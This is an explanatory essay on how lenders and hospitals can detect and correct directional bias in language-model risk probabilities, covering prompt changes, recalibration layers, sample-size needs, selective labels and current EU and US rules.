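A newer version of a model isn't always better calibrated. In *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026), the newest of three 70-billion-parameter Llama models matched human survey data least well. It got the direction of a relationship right in 10 of 14 cases, compared with 13 for each of the older two. The sample is small, but it doesn't support assuming that an update will reduce a bias.

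Anthropic released five versions of Claude Opus between February and September 2026, but a lender doesn't have to wait for new loans to finish after each update. Before switching, it can run the new version on old loan files with known outcomes and fit a new layer, as long as the model hasn't learned those outcomes in training. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of test cases for this purpose and going back to the old version if the new one is much less reliable. A lender that runs an open model on its own computers can postpone the update until it finishes these checks.

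## Can the interface correct it?

A lender that can't retrain a model can still change the interface between the model and the person who acts on its number: the wording of the request, the software that handles the answer and the screen that shows it. Rewording the request can change the model's probabilities a lot, but the lender needs outcomes or a known failure rate to tell whether the change was the right size. The lender can also use the language model only to read the file and calculate the risk with a conventional statistical model. This worked better in one medical test, but the statistical model had its own bias.

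### Warning the model about its bias

The easiest change is to add a warning to the model's instructions. Cho and Koshiyama told GPT-5.4 that AI systems often show optimism bias and that it should correct for this. Its mean estimate fell by 3.6 points, from 49.5 to 46.0 (rounded). They compare this drop with the model's Skew of +10.0 and conclude that the warning removed only about a third of the bias and didn't change its direction.

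The two figures aren't comparable, because Skew combines the answers to two questions and a change in a mean doesn't show which answers moved. Suppose a model starts at 55% for both success and failure, which gives a Skew of +10. A change of 3.6 points could then have any of these effects:

| Effect of the warning | P(success) | P(failure) | Skew | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 55.0 | +10.0 | 50.0 |
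| Both answers fall | 51.4 | 51.4 | +2.8 | 50.0 |
| Only the success answer falls | 51.4 | 55.0 | +6.4 | 48.2 |
| Success falls and failure rises | 51.4 | 58.6 | +10.0 | 46.4 |

The last row shows what a warning against optimism should achieve, but Skew doesn't reflect it at all. In the second row, Skew almost disappears, although the model is exactly as optimistic as before. The estimate of "a third" fits only the third row. It's also unclear which answers went into the mean. If it covered both questions in every scenario, a mean of 49.5 would imply a Skew of −1, not +10.

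Even when a warning works, the size of its correction is unknown. If the model was 2 points too optimistic, lowering its estimates of success by 3.6 points would make it pessimistic. General appeals for accuracy may do nothing. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), telling three small open models to make their stated confidence match their internal probabilities had no significant effect on average confidence, while changing the tone of the prompt consistently raised it.

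### Asking for several estimates

People can sometimes improve a guess by making a second one and averaging the two. Jhang (2026) tested a version of this on language models in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*. The prompt asked for five estimates and a weight for each, and software calculated the weighted average. One question described a keen hiker and birdwatcher, then asked how likely it was that he drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. Asking directly produced an estimate of 2%. Asking for five estimates produced figures from 0.5% to 5%, which averaged 1.9%.

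The main study covered six model set-ups, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and about 22,000 responses. Jhang registered 45 tests in advance. Some checked whether a bias existed, and others checked whether the five-estimate format changed it. Eleven tests showed a clear effect, but only one effect was clearly larger than the minimum size Jhang had set for an effect to matter, and it was harmful. In that test, Jhang told gpt-oss-120b that an event had happened and then asked for the event's probability, which should have been 100%. The five-estimate format increased the average error by about 10 points. For Sonnet, the same format reduced the average error by about 4 points.

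A follow-up with four models used problems whose answers can be calculated from the prompt. The first kind requires the model to update a base rate using a piece of evidence. The second requires it to combine rates for two groups, which the prompt states either as success rates or as failure rates. These are the average errors in percentage points:

| Problem | One estimate | One estimate after step-by-step arithmetic | Several estimates | Several estimates with weights |
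|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updating a base rate | 5.05 | 0.76 | 7.75 | 10.51 |
| Combining two groups | 7.89 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 2.13 |

On the second kind, several weighted estimates did better than one overall only because of Gemma 4. For the other three models, the average error rose by 2.8 points. Asking for weights seems to do harm in itself, since the errors changed by less than 0.1 points when Jhang ignored the weights and took a plain average of the same estimates.

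Step-by-step arithmetic worked best, but a loan file rarely contains the necessary numbers. The table also gives only the size of the errors, so it doesn't show whether any format would raise or lower a model's forecasts of failure.

Jhang found one small improvement that a lender could copy. For questions with three possible answers, the error fell from 8.7 to 7.4 points when the prompt didn't require the probabilities to sum to 100% and software rescaled them afterwards.

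### Small changes to the request

Changing only the prompt can reverse the direction of a model's calibration error. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) took answers that five small open models had given to factual questions and measured the token probability of each answer after two different prompts. The average probability was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after a prompt that asked for the model's best guess and the chance that it was right. The share of correct answers stayed the same, so the models looked underconfident in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset with the first prompt, and overconfident in all 20 with the second.

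Most of the shift came from the instructions. Asking for a short guess, without mentioning confidence, raised the average from 0.19 to 0.56 in one comparison. Changing the prompt also made a recalibration layer less accurate. When Kim and Kang fitted a Platt map with one prompt and used it with the other, the Brier score was 0.05 to 0.13 worse than with a map fitted to the prompt in use. That loss is at least seven times the gain from removing all of the invented model B's bias.

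That experiment held the models' written confidence fixed, so it did not test how a prompt changes a written percentage. In a separate test, Kim and Kang supplied the answers themselves and asked the models how likely each was to be right. Confidence scores for two correct names for the same thing differed by 15 points on average, and the more standard name scored higher. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reworded the request for confidence in seven ways, for example by asking for "certainty" instead of "probability" or using a scale of 0 to 10. Written confidence was less stable under these changes (robustness score 0.913) than under changes to the wording of the answer prompt (0.986).

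These findings all concern confidence in an answer, mostly in small models. Still, a lender that edits its prompt, even just to ask for shorter replies, should refit its recalibration layer or at least check it on past loans.

### Putting the base rate in the prompt

Since the bias disappeared on questions that stated the probability, a lender might add a line to each restaurant's file saying that 25% of restaurant loans fail. The model would then have to combine that figure with the rest of the file, and might just repeat the 25%.

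Current models can combine a base rate with new evidence when the problem is laid out neatly. In one of Jhang's experiments, a condition affected 1%, 10% or 30% of cases, and a test for it caught 90% of true cases but also flagged 10% of the others. The correct probabilities of having the condition after a positive result are 8%, 50% and 79%. The models' direct answers to problems like this were close to correct.

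The models did worse when the same kind of information was part of a story. On a scale of 0 to 100, 14 of Qwen3-8B's 32 responses matched one of the percentages in the story, and its average error was 33 points. In a larger test of four models, 31% of responses contained a number copied from the prompt. Jhang tried scales of 0 to 13 and 0 to 15, which made copying harder. The share of copied numbers fell below 2%, but the average error rose by about 7 points, so the models weren't using the information any better.

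Copying is easy to miss in lending because a model that answers 25% for every restaurant has an average signed error of zero. But with a 20% threshold, the lender would review them all.

To detect whether a model is copying the stated failure rate, the lender should check whether restaurants with different prospects still get different probabilities. Running the same file with two different stated rates doesn't reveal copying. If the stated rate rises from 10% to 25%, a model that weighs the evidence properly might go from 17% to 38%, while one that copies would go from 10% to 25%, and both increases are about 1.10 in logits. The lender could also leave the rate out of the prompt and have software adjust the average probability to match it afterwards, which keeps the model's ranking of the loans.

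### Letting a statistical model calculate the risk

A more radical change is to stop asking the language model for a probability. Bateni and Abdolali (2026), in *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles*, built such a system for children with suspected appendicitis. It works like this:

1. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads the notes and fills in a fixed list of variables, such as temperature, white blood cell count and the diameter of the appendix on ultrasound.
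2. Ordinary software checks each value and replaces impossible ones, such as a temperature of 50°C, with a blank.
3. XGBoost, a statistical method that combines many small decision trees, calculates the risk from the variables.
4. The language model writes a summary for the doctor.

The researchers trained the statistical model on 580 patients from a hospital in Regensburg, Germany. They tested the whole system on 202 others from the same hospital and 301 from a hospital in Düsseldorf. For comparison, they gave the same notes to language models and asked for a yes/no diagnosis:

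| System | Regensburg: missed cases (of 86) | Regensburg: false alarms (of 116) | Düsseldorf: missed cases (of 230) | Düsseldorf: false alarms (of 71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined system | 2 | 28 | 15 | 43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 21 | 47 | 57 | 31 |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 17 | 34 | 78 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 36 | 26 | 76 | 13 |

In Regensburg, the combined system made fewer mistakes of both kinds than the same language model alone. In Düsseldorf, it missed far fewer cases but raised more false alarms, and it correctly cleared only 28 of the 71 children without appendicitis (39.4%). Some of that difference comes from a lower threshold for flagging appendicitis. Of the 43 children the system cleared, 15 had appendicitis (35%). If a missed case has a weight of 4 and a false alarm a weight of 1, as in the lending example, flagging every child in Düsseldorf would have produced a lower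 weighted error total than using the system (71 against 103).

The test was also easier than real use. The hospitals had released tables rather than notes, so the researchers turned each table into text with a template and had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite it. Recovering the variables from such text is easier than recovering them from a doctor's abbreviations. The list of variables also includes the length of the hospital stay, which nobody knows when a child arrives.

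The design didn't remove directional bias. In Regensburg, the statistical model's risks were much too high. Judging by its calibration intercept, a stated risk of 50% meant a true risk of about 5%. In Düsseldorf, a stated 50% meant just under 50%, but high risks were too high and low risks too low. Bateni and Abdolali recalibrated the risks and reduced the ECE from 16.7% to 3.9% in Regensburg and from 9.6% to 2.6% in Düsseldorf. They acknowledge that they fitted and tested each correction on the same patients, so these figures probably overstate the improvement. If applied in Düsseldorf, the Regensburg correction would have turned an accurate 50% into about 5%.

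The main advantage for a lender is that the statistical model producing the number stays the same until the lender changes it. A new prompt or language model can affect only the extracted facts, which an analyst can compare with the file. Errors in those facts can still lean one way. If the language model records "no missed payments" whenever a file is vague, the calculated risks will be too low, and a check for impossible values won't catch the error. A lender with no finished loans can't train the statistical model, though it may be able to use one trained on another lender's loans.

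### What people do with a calibrated number

When an analyst makes the final decision, a corrected probability helps only if the analyst acts on it. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) tested this with predictions from a neural network, not a language model. In one experiment, 150 people saw rain forecasts and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people played loan officers. They rated how likely they were to approve each loan, saw the predicted chance of repayment and could then change their rating.

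Isotonic regression had reduced the network's ECE from 8.9% to 0.8% for rain and from 6.4% to 0.6% for loans, but people's ratings followed the calibrated predictions only about as closely as the original ones. Ratings followed the predictions more closely when the researchers also adjusted the predictions for how people perceive probabilities, although in the loan experiment, combining calibration with this adjustment wasn't significantly better than the adjustment alone. Reported trust was about the same for every version except one with random outcomes.

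Nizri and colleagues used correlation to measure how closely people followed the predictions, but correlation is a poor test for directional bias. If a correction raised every forecast of rain by 8 points and everyone became a little more willing to cancel, the correlation wouldn't change. So the experiments don't show that removing a directional bias has no effect on decisions.

The adjustment for perception could also cause trouble for a lender. It assumes that people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller, so it displays a number that should feel like the true one. With the study's settings, a true risk of 25% would appear as about 19%. An analyst who judges the risk by feel might react correctly, but one who follows a written rule to review loans at 20% or more would not review the loan.

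Exaggerated confidence may sometimes help. Nizri and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Kailas Vodrahalli and co-authors in which people made more accurate decisions when an AI system appeared more confident than it should have been. That makes sense if people would otherwise ignore good advice. But Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, found that people trust overconfident language models too much, both in English and in other languages. A lender would have to find out whether its own analysts trust the model too little or too much before choosing a display to offset that mistake.

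### Showing a number that has already been corrected

Analysts who have used a model for a while may know that its predictions are too low and adjust them on their own. If the lender then adds a recalibration layer without telling them, they may correct the number twice. With the 8-point bias from the lending example, the layer raises 17% to 25% and the analyst raises it again to 33%. An analyst who does this with every loan will review loans with a true risk of 12% or more, instead of 20% or more. The experiments by Nizri and colleagues don't show how common this is, because each participant saw only one version of the predictions.

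Showing both numbers ("model: 17%, corrected: 25%") lets the analyst see that the correction has already been made, but the uncorrected number can still influence their estimate. An analyst who averages the two gets 21%, which undoes half the correction and moves the effective threshold to 24%. This error is smaller than correcting twice, but it leads the analyst to miss failing loans.

A range can mislead in a different way. If the model's repeated answers vary between 12% and 22%, that range shows random variation and misses the true risk of 25%. A range around the corrected number is safer, but it shouldn't change the decision. When the costs are fixed, the expected cost of skipping a review depends only on the average probability, so a loan at 25% deserves a review whether the range is 24–26% or 10–40%. A wide range is mainly a reason to ask the borrower for more information. Analysts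 who habitually look at the lower end would bring back the bias the layer removed.

When language models gave advice, stating the chances of both failure and success reduced the effect of wording, and it might do the same for loan analysts. The screen should show the corrected chance of failure, 25%, and the remainder, 75%. The model's own two answers, 17% and 75%, add up to only 92%, so an analyst who saw them would have to guess where the missing 8 points belong.

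A lender can test these displays on finished loans before adopting one. It can give analysts the old files with different displays and count how many failing loans they miss and how many sound ones they review.

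## Should the institution that uses the number correct it?

A lender is better able than the model's developer to correct the probabilities, because it knows its own costs and borrowers and eventually finds out which of its loans failed. However, a lender's own records can make an accurate model look biased, and a small lender may never have enough records to fit a reliable recalibration layer.

### Calibrating an expert

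Long before language models existed, decision theorists gave the job of correcting a forecast to the person who uses it. Morris (1977), in *Combining Expert Judgments*, built on a 1974 framework in which an expert's probability is evidence that the decision-maker has to interpret. Morris proved that if the expert is calibrated, decision-makers should multiply their own probabilities by the expert's and rescale the results to sum to one. The paper also gives decision-makers a method for using their own judgement to calibrate an expert.

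Multiplying two probabilities can count the same fact twice. Suppose a lender and a model both give a restaurant a 25% chance of failing because both know that a quarter of restaurants fail. The products are 0.0625 for failure and 0.5625 for survival, which rescale to a 10% chance of failure. Clemen (1986), in *Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities*, objected that a later version of Morris's rule cannot account for this kind of overlap, and that a decision-maker who calibrates the expert properly has to model the overlap anyway.

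A recalibration layer fitted to outcomes avoids the multiplication. It replaces 17% with the share of loans that failed when the model gave 17%, so the lender doesn't have to work out how much information the model's estimate already reflects. An analyst who then adjusts the result for something in the loan file could still count that fact twice.

*Calibration and the Expert Problem*, from the same journal issue as Clemen's reply, suggests that calibration can't be usefully defined independently of the decision-maker. In the earlier example of errors that cancel out, the model's 15% risk estimate was right for all loans together but 10 points too low for restaurants. A bank that lends to both industries and ignores the difference would find the model calibrated, while a bank that lends only to restaurants would not. A developer can't calibrate that number for both banks with a single adjustment.

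Intelligence agencies provide a human precedent. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made between 2005 and 2011, each expressed as one of nine fixed probabilities from 0/10 to 10/10. The forecasts tended to be too close to 50%, and multiplying every logit by 2.2 reduced the typical gap between forecast and frequency from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. Rounding the corrected forecasts back to the nine values left a gap of 4.6 points.

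These analysts had almost no directional bias, since their average forecast was within a percentage point of the share of events that happened. So the study shows that an institution can correct hedging, but not that it can correct directional bias. The rounding also had a drawback that doesn't show up in the average. It turned a forecast of 1 in 10 into 0, so a minister who prepares for any risk above 5% would ignore a risk they would otherwise have prepared for.

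Mandel and Barnes suggest that an agency with a stable bias could correct forecasts after the analysts finish and before the reports reach their readers. They advise other agencies to study their own forecasts before copying the adjustment. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, found underconfidence again in 2,013 forecasts that analysts expressed in words. Keeping a record of forecasts and outcomes takes work, because subject experts had to decide what had happened in each case, and about a fifth of the numerical forecasts were too vague for a clear verdict.

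### How well local corrections work

Alidaee, Khanna and Koning (2026), in *Learning about Markets from Models*, fitted a separate Platt map for each of three large employers in Mexico. The predictor was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and not a language model. It used a 42-question personality test to estimate the chance that a new worker would stay for more than 90 days. The researchers sorted workers into ten groups by predicted chance and averaged the gaps between prediction and outcome:

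| Employer | Workers with outcomes | Stayed over 90 days | Average gap before | Average gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,682 | 35.8% | 8.4 points | 5.4 points |
| B | 3,123 | 66.1% | 8.8 points | 5.9 points |
| C | 3,314 | 41.2% | 6.3 points | 3.8 points |

They tested each map on workers it had not been fitted to, so the improvement is probably real, but about 60% to 67% of the gap remained. Some of that is due to chance, because each of employer A's ten groups contained only about 168 people. The gaps are also unsigned, so they don't show whether the maps removed a directional bias.

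Each employer needed its own data, because a model trained at one predicted no better than chance who would stay at the others. A general language model would probably transfer better, since the employers' models had each learned from a single employer's workers. But the share of workers who stayed differed by 30 percentage points between employers A and B, and the intercept of a Platt map depends on that share.

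Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, tested how many local cases a correction needs. Most of the study used simulated patients, whose true risks were known. The predictors were statistical models and neural networks that read tables of patient data. Ebrahim updated them with 100 or 500 local cases by changing the intercept, changing both the intercept and slope, or using isotonic regression.

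With 100 cases, all three updates worsened models developed on 500 patients. In one scenario where 10% of patients had the event, updating the intercept and slope raised a neural network's average error from 1.5 to 3.5 points. With 500 cases, the first two methods left these models about as accurate or slightly better, and helped a lot only when the original model was poor. Isotonic regression did worst with both sample sizes. Even with 500 cases, updating added 0.4 to 1.1 points of error to three of the four models that had already been trained on 3,000 patients from the same population.

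The results on real data were more encouraging because the original errors were much larger. Models developed in a setting where 80% of stroke patients died or became dependent greatly overestimated the risk in one where 55% did. Updating the intercept and slope with data from 500 local patients cut the average error from 20–22 points to 1.4–2.3. The sepsis models had underestimated the risk, and the same update cut their average error from 12–14 points to 2.5–3.3.

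The difference follows from a simple calculation. Suppose a lender estimates the model's average error from n finished loans and subtracts it from every forecast. Chance variation in the outcomes gives that estimate a variance of about p(1 − p)/n, where p is the failure rate. The correction reduces the expected squared error only if this variance is smaller than the square of the bias, which means

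n > p(1 − p) / bias².

For loans with a 25% failure rate and an 8-point bias, the break-even point is 0.1875/0.0064, or about 30 loans. For a 2-point bias, it is about 470. With a 10% event rate and an average error of 1.5 points, as in Ebrahim's scenario, it is 400 cases, which fits the finding that correcting with 100 cases did harm and correcting with 500 did not. At the break-even point, the corrected forecasts are only as good as the uncorrected ones, so the lender should want several times as many loans.

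### The label budget

A lender that wants a separate correction for every kind of case needs far more outcomes. The number required to estimate a rate p to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / 0.05².

For a rate near 50%, this gives about 384 outcomes per group. Six subjects, six languages and two wordings of the question make 72 groups, which together need 72 × 384 = 27,648 outcomes. Few lenders have that many finished loans, and even fewer have them spread evenly across the groups.

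An additive model reduces the number of outcomes needed by assuming that each factor shifts the logit by the same amount whatever the others are. It has 12 parameters: one intercept, five coefficients for the subjects, five for the languages and one for the wording. If the loans are spread evenly, about 12 × 384 = 4,608 outcomes give roughly the same precision in every group.

The additive model's drawback is that it assumes the factors don't interact. Suppose the model understates risk by 8 points for restaurants with English files and for software firms with Spanish files, and makes no error for the other two combinations. Every industry and every language then has an average error of −4 points. The additive model would raise all the forecasts by about 4 points, which halves the error in two groups and creates an error of about 4 points in the other two. Letting subject and language interact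 freely would fix this, but it adds 25 coefficients.

A lender can measure the effect of wording without collecting separate outcomes for each version of a question. It can put both versions to the model for the same loan. Because both share the same outcome, the outcome cancels when the lender subtracts one signed error from the other, leaving the difference between the two stated probabilities. The lender can therefore measure that difference on loans that are still open. This halves the full budget to 13,824 outcomes. A lender that uses only one wording doesn't need the comparison.

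Translating an English file into Spanish can show how language alone changes the model's estimate. It doesn't show whether businesses that submit Spanish files fail more often than the model predicts, because those businesses may differ from businesses that submit English files in ways that a translation doesn't reflect.

The lender should start with the groups where an error would change the most decisions, which it can find by running its open loans through the model. Suppose 120 of its 400 restaurants have a stated risk between 12% and 20%, compared with 30 of its 900 software firms. If the model is 8 points too low, the lender wrongly skips reviewing all of these loans. With an average true risk of 24% and the costs used earlier, each skipped review loses 0.20 units, for a total of 24 units among restaurants and 6 among software firms. Restaurant outcomes are therefore more urgent, even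 though the lender has more than twice as many software firms.

Within each group, the lender should choose loans at random from those old enough to have finished. Picking the loans whose files are easiest to find could introduce another bias. If loans take years to finish, the lender can have the model forecast something that happens sooner, such as a missed payment within 90 days, and correct that forecast first. That correction may not suit forecasts of failure, so the lender would have to base its decisions on the missed-payment forecasts until more loans finish.

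### What the records leave out

A lender only learns whether an applicant defaults if it makes the loan. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, and it can reverse the apparent direction of a bias.

Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 loan applicants a 17% risk of default. Loan officers then interview them all. Half make a good impression and have a true risk of 15%, and the other half make a bad one and have a true risk of 35%, for an average of 25%. If the officers accept only the first half, 75 of the 500 loans fail. In the records of those loans, the model appears to overstate risk by 2 points, although it understates risk by 8 points for applicants as a whole.

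A layer fitted to those records is right for applicants who pass the interview, as long as the officers keep selecting people in the same way. If the lender dropped the interviews because it thought the corrected model made them unnecessary, it would accept all the applicants at 15%, and a quarter of them would fail.

If the lender instead accepts everyone below a fixed stated risk and uses no other information, the records are accurate below that cutoff but contain nothing about applicants above it.

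The hiring data came from a better design. During an introductory period, the employers gave the test to the people they hired and recorded who stayed, but they hired as they always had, without using the scores. The test therefore couldn't affect which outcomes Alidaee and colleagues saw. But all 8,119 workers had passed the employers' older selection process, and the 172,242 later applications had no retention outcomes. Applying the maps to those applications assumes that people the older process would have rejected behave like those it accepted.

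A lender can learn about rejected applicants by accepting a few of them at random. If it accepts one in 20 of those just above its cutoff, it can count each of those loans 20 times when fitting the layer, to represent the applicants it turned down as well. Some of these loans will fail, and the lender has to treat the losses as the cost of the information.

Decisions can also change the outcome. In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this performative prediction. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 1,000 loans each have a 25% risk of failing without a review. The lender reviews them all, and the analysts rescue 40% of those that would have failed. (If a failure costs 10 units, not reviewing a loan that would fail costs 4 on average, as in the earlier examples.) Only 150 loans fail, so the model seems to have overestimated the risk by 10 percentage points.

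A layer fitted to these outcomes would lower the forecasts to 15%. That is below the 20% threshold, so the lender would stop reviewing such loans and 25% of them would fail. The next update would raise the forecasts to 25% and the reviews would start again. No forecast can match the resulting failure rate here, because a forecast of 20% or more triggers a review that lowers the rate to 15%, and any lower forecast leaves it at 25%.

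The solution is to predict the chance that a loan will fail if it isn't reviewed, and to fit the layer only to unreviewed loans. This requires leaving a random few of the loans above the threshold unreviewed. Skipping 50 reviews at a true risk of 25% has an expected cost of 12.5 units. A hospital usually can't withhold treatment for this purpose, but it may have records from before it began using the model.

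Both problems make overstated risk harder to detect than understated risk. When the model's risk estimate is too low and the lender accepts an applicant or skips a review because of it, the lender sees the results. When the estimate is too high, the applicant goes elsewhere or an analyst intervenes, and the lender doesn't see the error. A lender that corrects only the errors it can see will tend to raise its forecasts.

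### Correcting the number or moving the threshold

If one map covers all loans and keeps their ranking, a lender can move the threshold instead of correcting the probability. The layer that adds 0.49 to every logit raises 13.3% to 20%, so reviewing loans with an uncorrected probability of at least 13.3% gives exactly the same decisions. Some other uses of the number break the equivalence:

| How the lender uses the number | Does moving the threshold have the same effect as correcting the number? |
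|---|---|
| Reviews loans above a threshold, with one map for all | Yes |
| Reviews loans above a threshold, with one map per industry | Only if each industry has its own threshold |
| Reviews the 50 riskiest loans, with one map for all | Yes, because neither changes which loans it reviews |
| Adds up the probabilities to forecast losses | No, it has to correct the number |

In the example of errors that cancel out, the lender would need thresholds of 10% for restaurants and 30% for software firms. Anyone who saw those figures without an explanation might think the lender cared more about losses in one industry than in the other.

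In the hiring study, an employer with a fixed number of jobs would choose the same people before and after Platt scaling, because the order of the applicants doesn't change. The level of the probabilities matters when finding the best employer for each applicant, because that requires comparing probabilities from different models. Alidaee and colleagues estimated that sending the top-scoring fifth of applicants to their best match would raise their predicted chance of staying by 26.9 points. After they adjusted the three models to the same average, the gain fell by 7 points.

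Keeping the correction and the threshold separate also makes later changes safer. If a lender has moved its threshold to 13.3%, a new manager can't tell how much of that reflects costs and how much reflects the model's bias. When a new model version removes the bias, someone has to remember to move the threshold back.

Corrections by group can raise legal problems in either form. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from treating applicants differently because of race, sex or national origin. Language can be closely linked to national origin, so a US lender should get legal advice before applying a different correction to Spanish-language files.

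### Who is responsible under current rules

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) sets no limit on directional bias, but it divides responsibility for an AI system between the provider, which develops it, and the deployer, which uses it. For systems the act classifies as high-risk, the provider must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, state it in the instructions and monitor the system after release. The deployer must follow those instructions, assign people to oversee the system, make sure that any input data it controls are suitable, and monitor how the system works.

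These high-risk duties don't apply yet. An amending regulation, (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products, according to the trade association Leaseurope. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Shumaker's *EU AI Act* lists recruitment and credit scoring among the uses subject to the 2027 date. The amendments also widen the legal basis for processing personal data to detect certain biases, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This could make it easier to check errors by group.

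The credit category covers the creditworthiness of individuals, so it doesn't apply to a lender that assesses only companies. A lender that turns a general-purpose model into a credit scorer for individuals can become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then have the provider's duties as well as the deployer's, and couldn't leave the accuracy of the scores to the company that trained the model.

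US banking agencies place more of the responsibility on the bank, but their guidance has little legal force. On 17 April, the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued by the Federal Reserve and two other agencies, replaced the 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7. The new guidance recommends comparing a model's output with real outcomes and considering recalibration when the two persistently differ. It recommends the same for vendor models, where the comparison can support an "overlay", an adjustment to the output. A recalibration layer fits that description well.

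However, ignoring the guidance does not in itself expose a bank to criticism from supervisors. The guidance also excludes generative AI, so a layer that a bank fits by logistic regression may count as a model even though the language model that supplies its input does not. A layer that adds a fixed constant might not count either, because the guidance's definition of a model leaves out simple arithmetic.

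In November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework to help its examiners assess generative AI. Its title, *Super Intelligence* (2026), is the agency's new term for AI. The framework covers credit decisions, and its 16 components include performance monitoring, testing and vendor risk. Examiners can expect stronger controls where a failure would do more harm. But the framework creates no supervisory expectations for banks, as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have their own questions and risk tiers for examiners.

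Medical-device law puts more of the burden on the manufacturer. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation (2017/745), anyone who modifies a device already on the market in a way that could affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's obligations. A hospital that adds a recalibration layer to approved diagnostic software could therefore become legally responsible for the whole product. The regulation does let hospitals make devices for their own patients under certain conditions, one of which is that no equivalent product meets those patients' needs.

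In the United States, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets a manufacturer change a device without a new application if the Food and Drug Administration has already authorised a plan for the change. Such a plan could have the manufacturer recalibrate the device to each hospital's patients, using outcomes supplied by the hospital. These rules cover software intended for a medical purpose, so they may not apply to a general chatbot that a doctor consults informally.

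### Small lenders and shared faults

Many institutions can't do this work alone. If 200 of a bank's business loans finish each year and 5% of them fail, the bank sees ten failures a year. It would take 20 years to collect the 200 failures that Van Calster and colleagues cite as a minimum for a precise calibration curve, and the language model would have changed many times by then. US guidance doesn't solve this problem, because it is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also repeats that community banks don't have to validate their models every year.

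Knowing the data also doesn't guarantee a neutral correction. A bank may prefer lower forecasts of failure because they make its loans look safer, and a manager whose pay depends on lending has a similar reason to favour them. The Federal Reserve guidance recommends that experts with enough independence and authority challenge a bank's models. A small lender may have only one person who understands the layer, probably the person who built it.

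Private corrections also have a drawback for other users. If 500 lenders each discover that a model understates restaurant failures and fix it in their own software, the developer may never hear about it. New customers and lenders without enough data to correct the number themselves are then left with the uncorrected one.

Many lenders couldn't detect the bias on their own. Suppose 50 lenders each have 40 finished restaurant loans, of which about a quarter failed. A single lender's estimate of the model's average error has a margin of about ±13 points, so an 8-point bias could easily be chance. If the lenders combine their 2,000 outcomes, the margin falls to about ±2 points. They could do this without sharing loan files. Each would report the number of loans and the average signed error for each industry, along with the model version and prompt it used.

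Pooling works only for the part of the error that the lenders share. A lender with strict screening might find that the model predicts too many failures among its loans, while another finds the opposite, and averaging their errors would hide both. A new lender could still start from the combined figures and adjust them with its own offset as its loans finish. If the errors at most lenders have the same sign and a similar size, the developer has good evidence of a fault in the model. It should then tell the lenders when it releases a fix, so that they can remove their own corrections.
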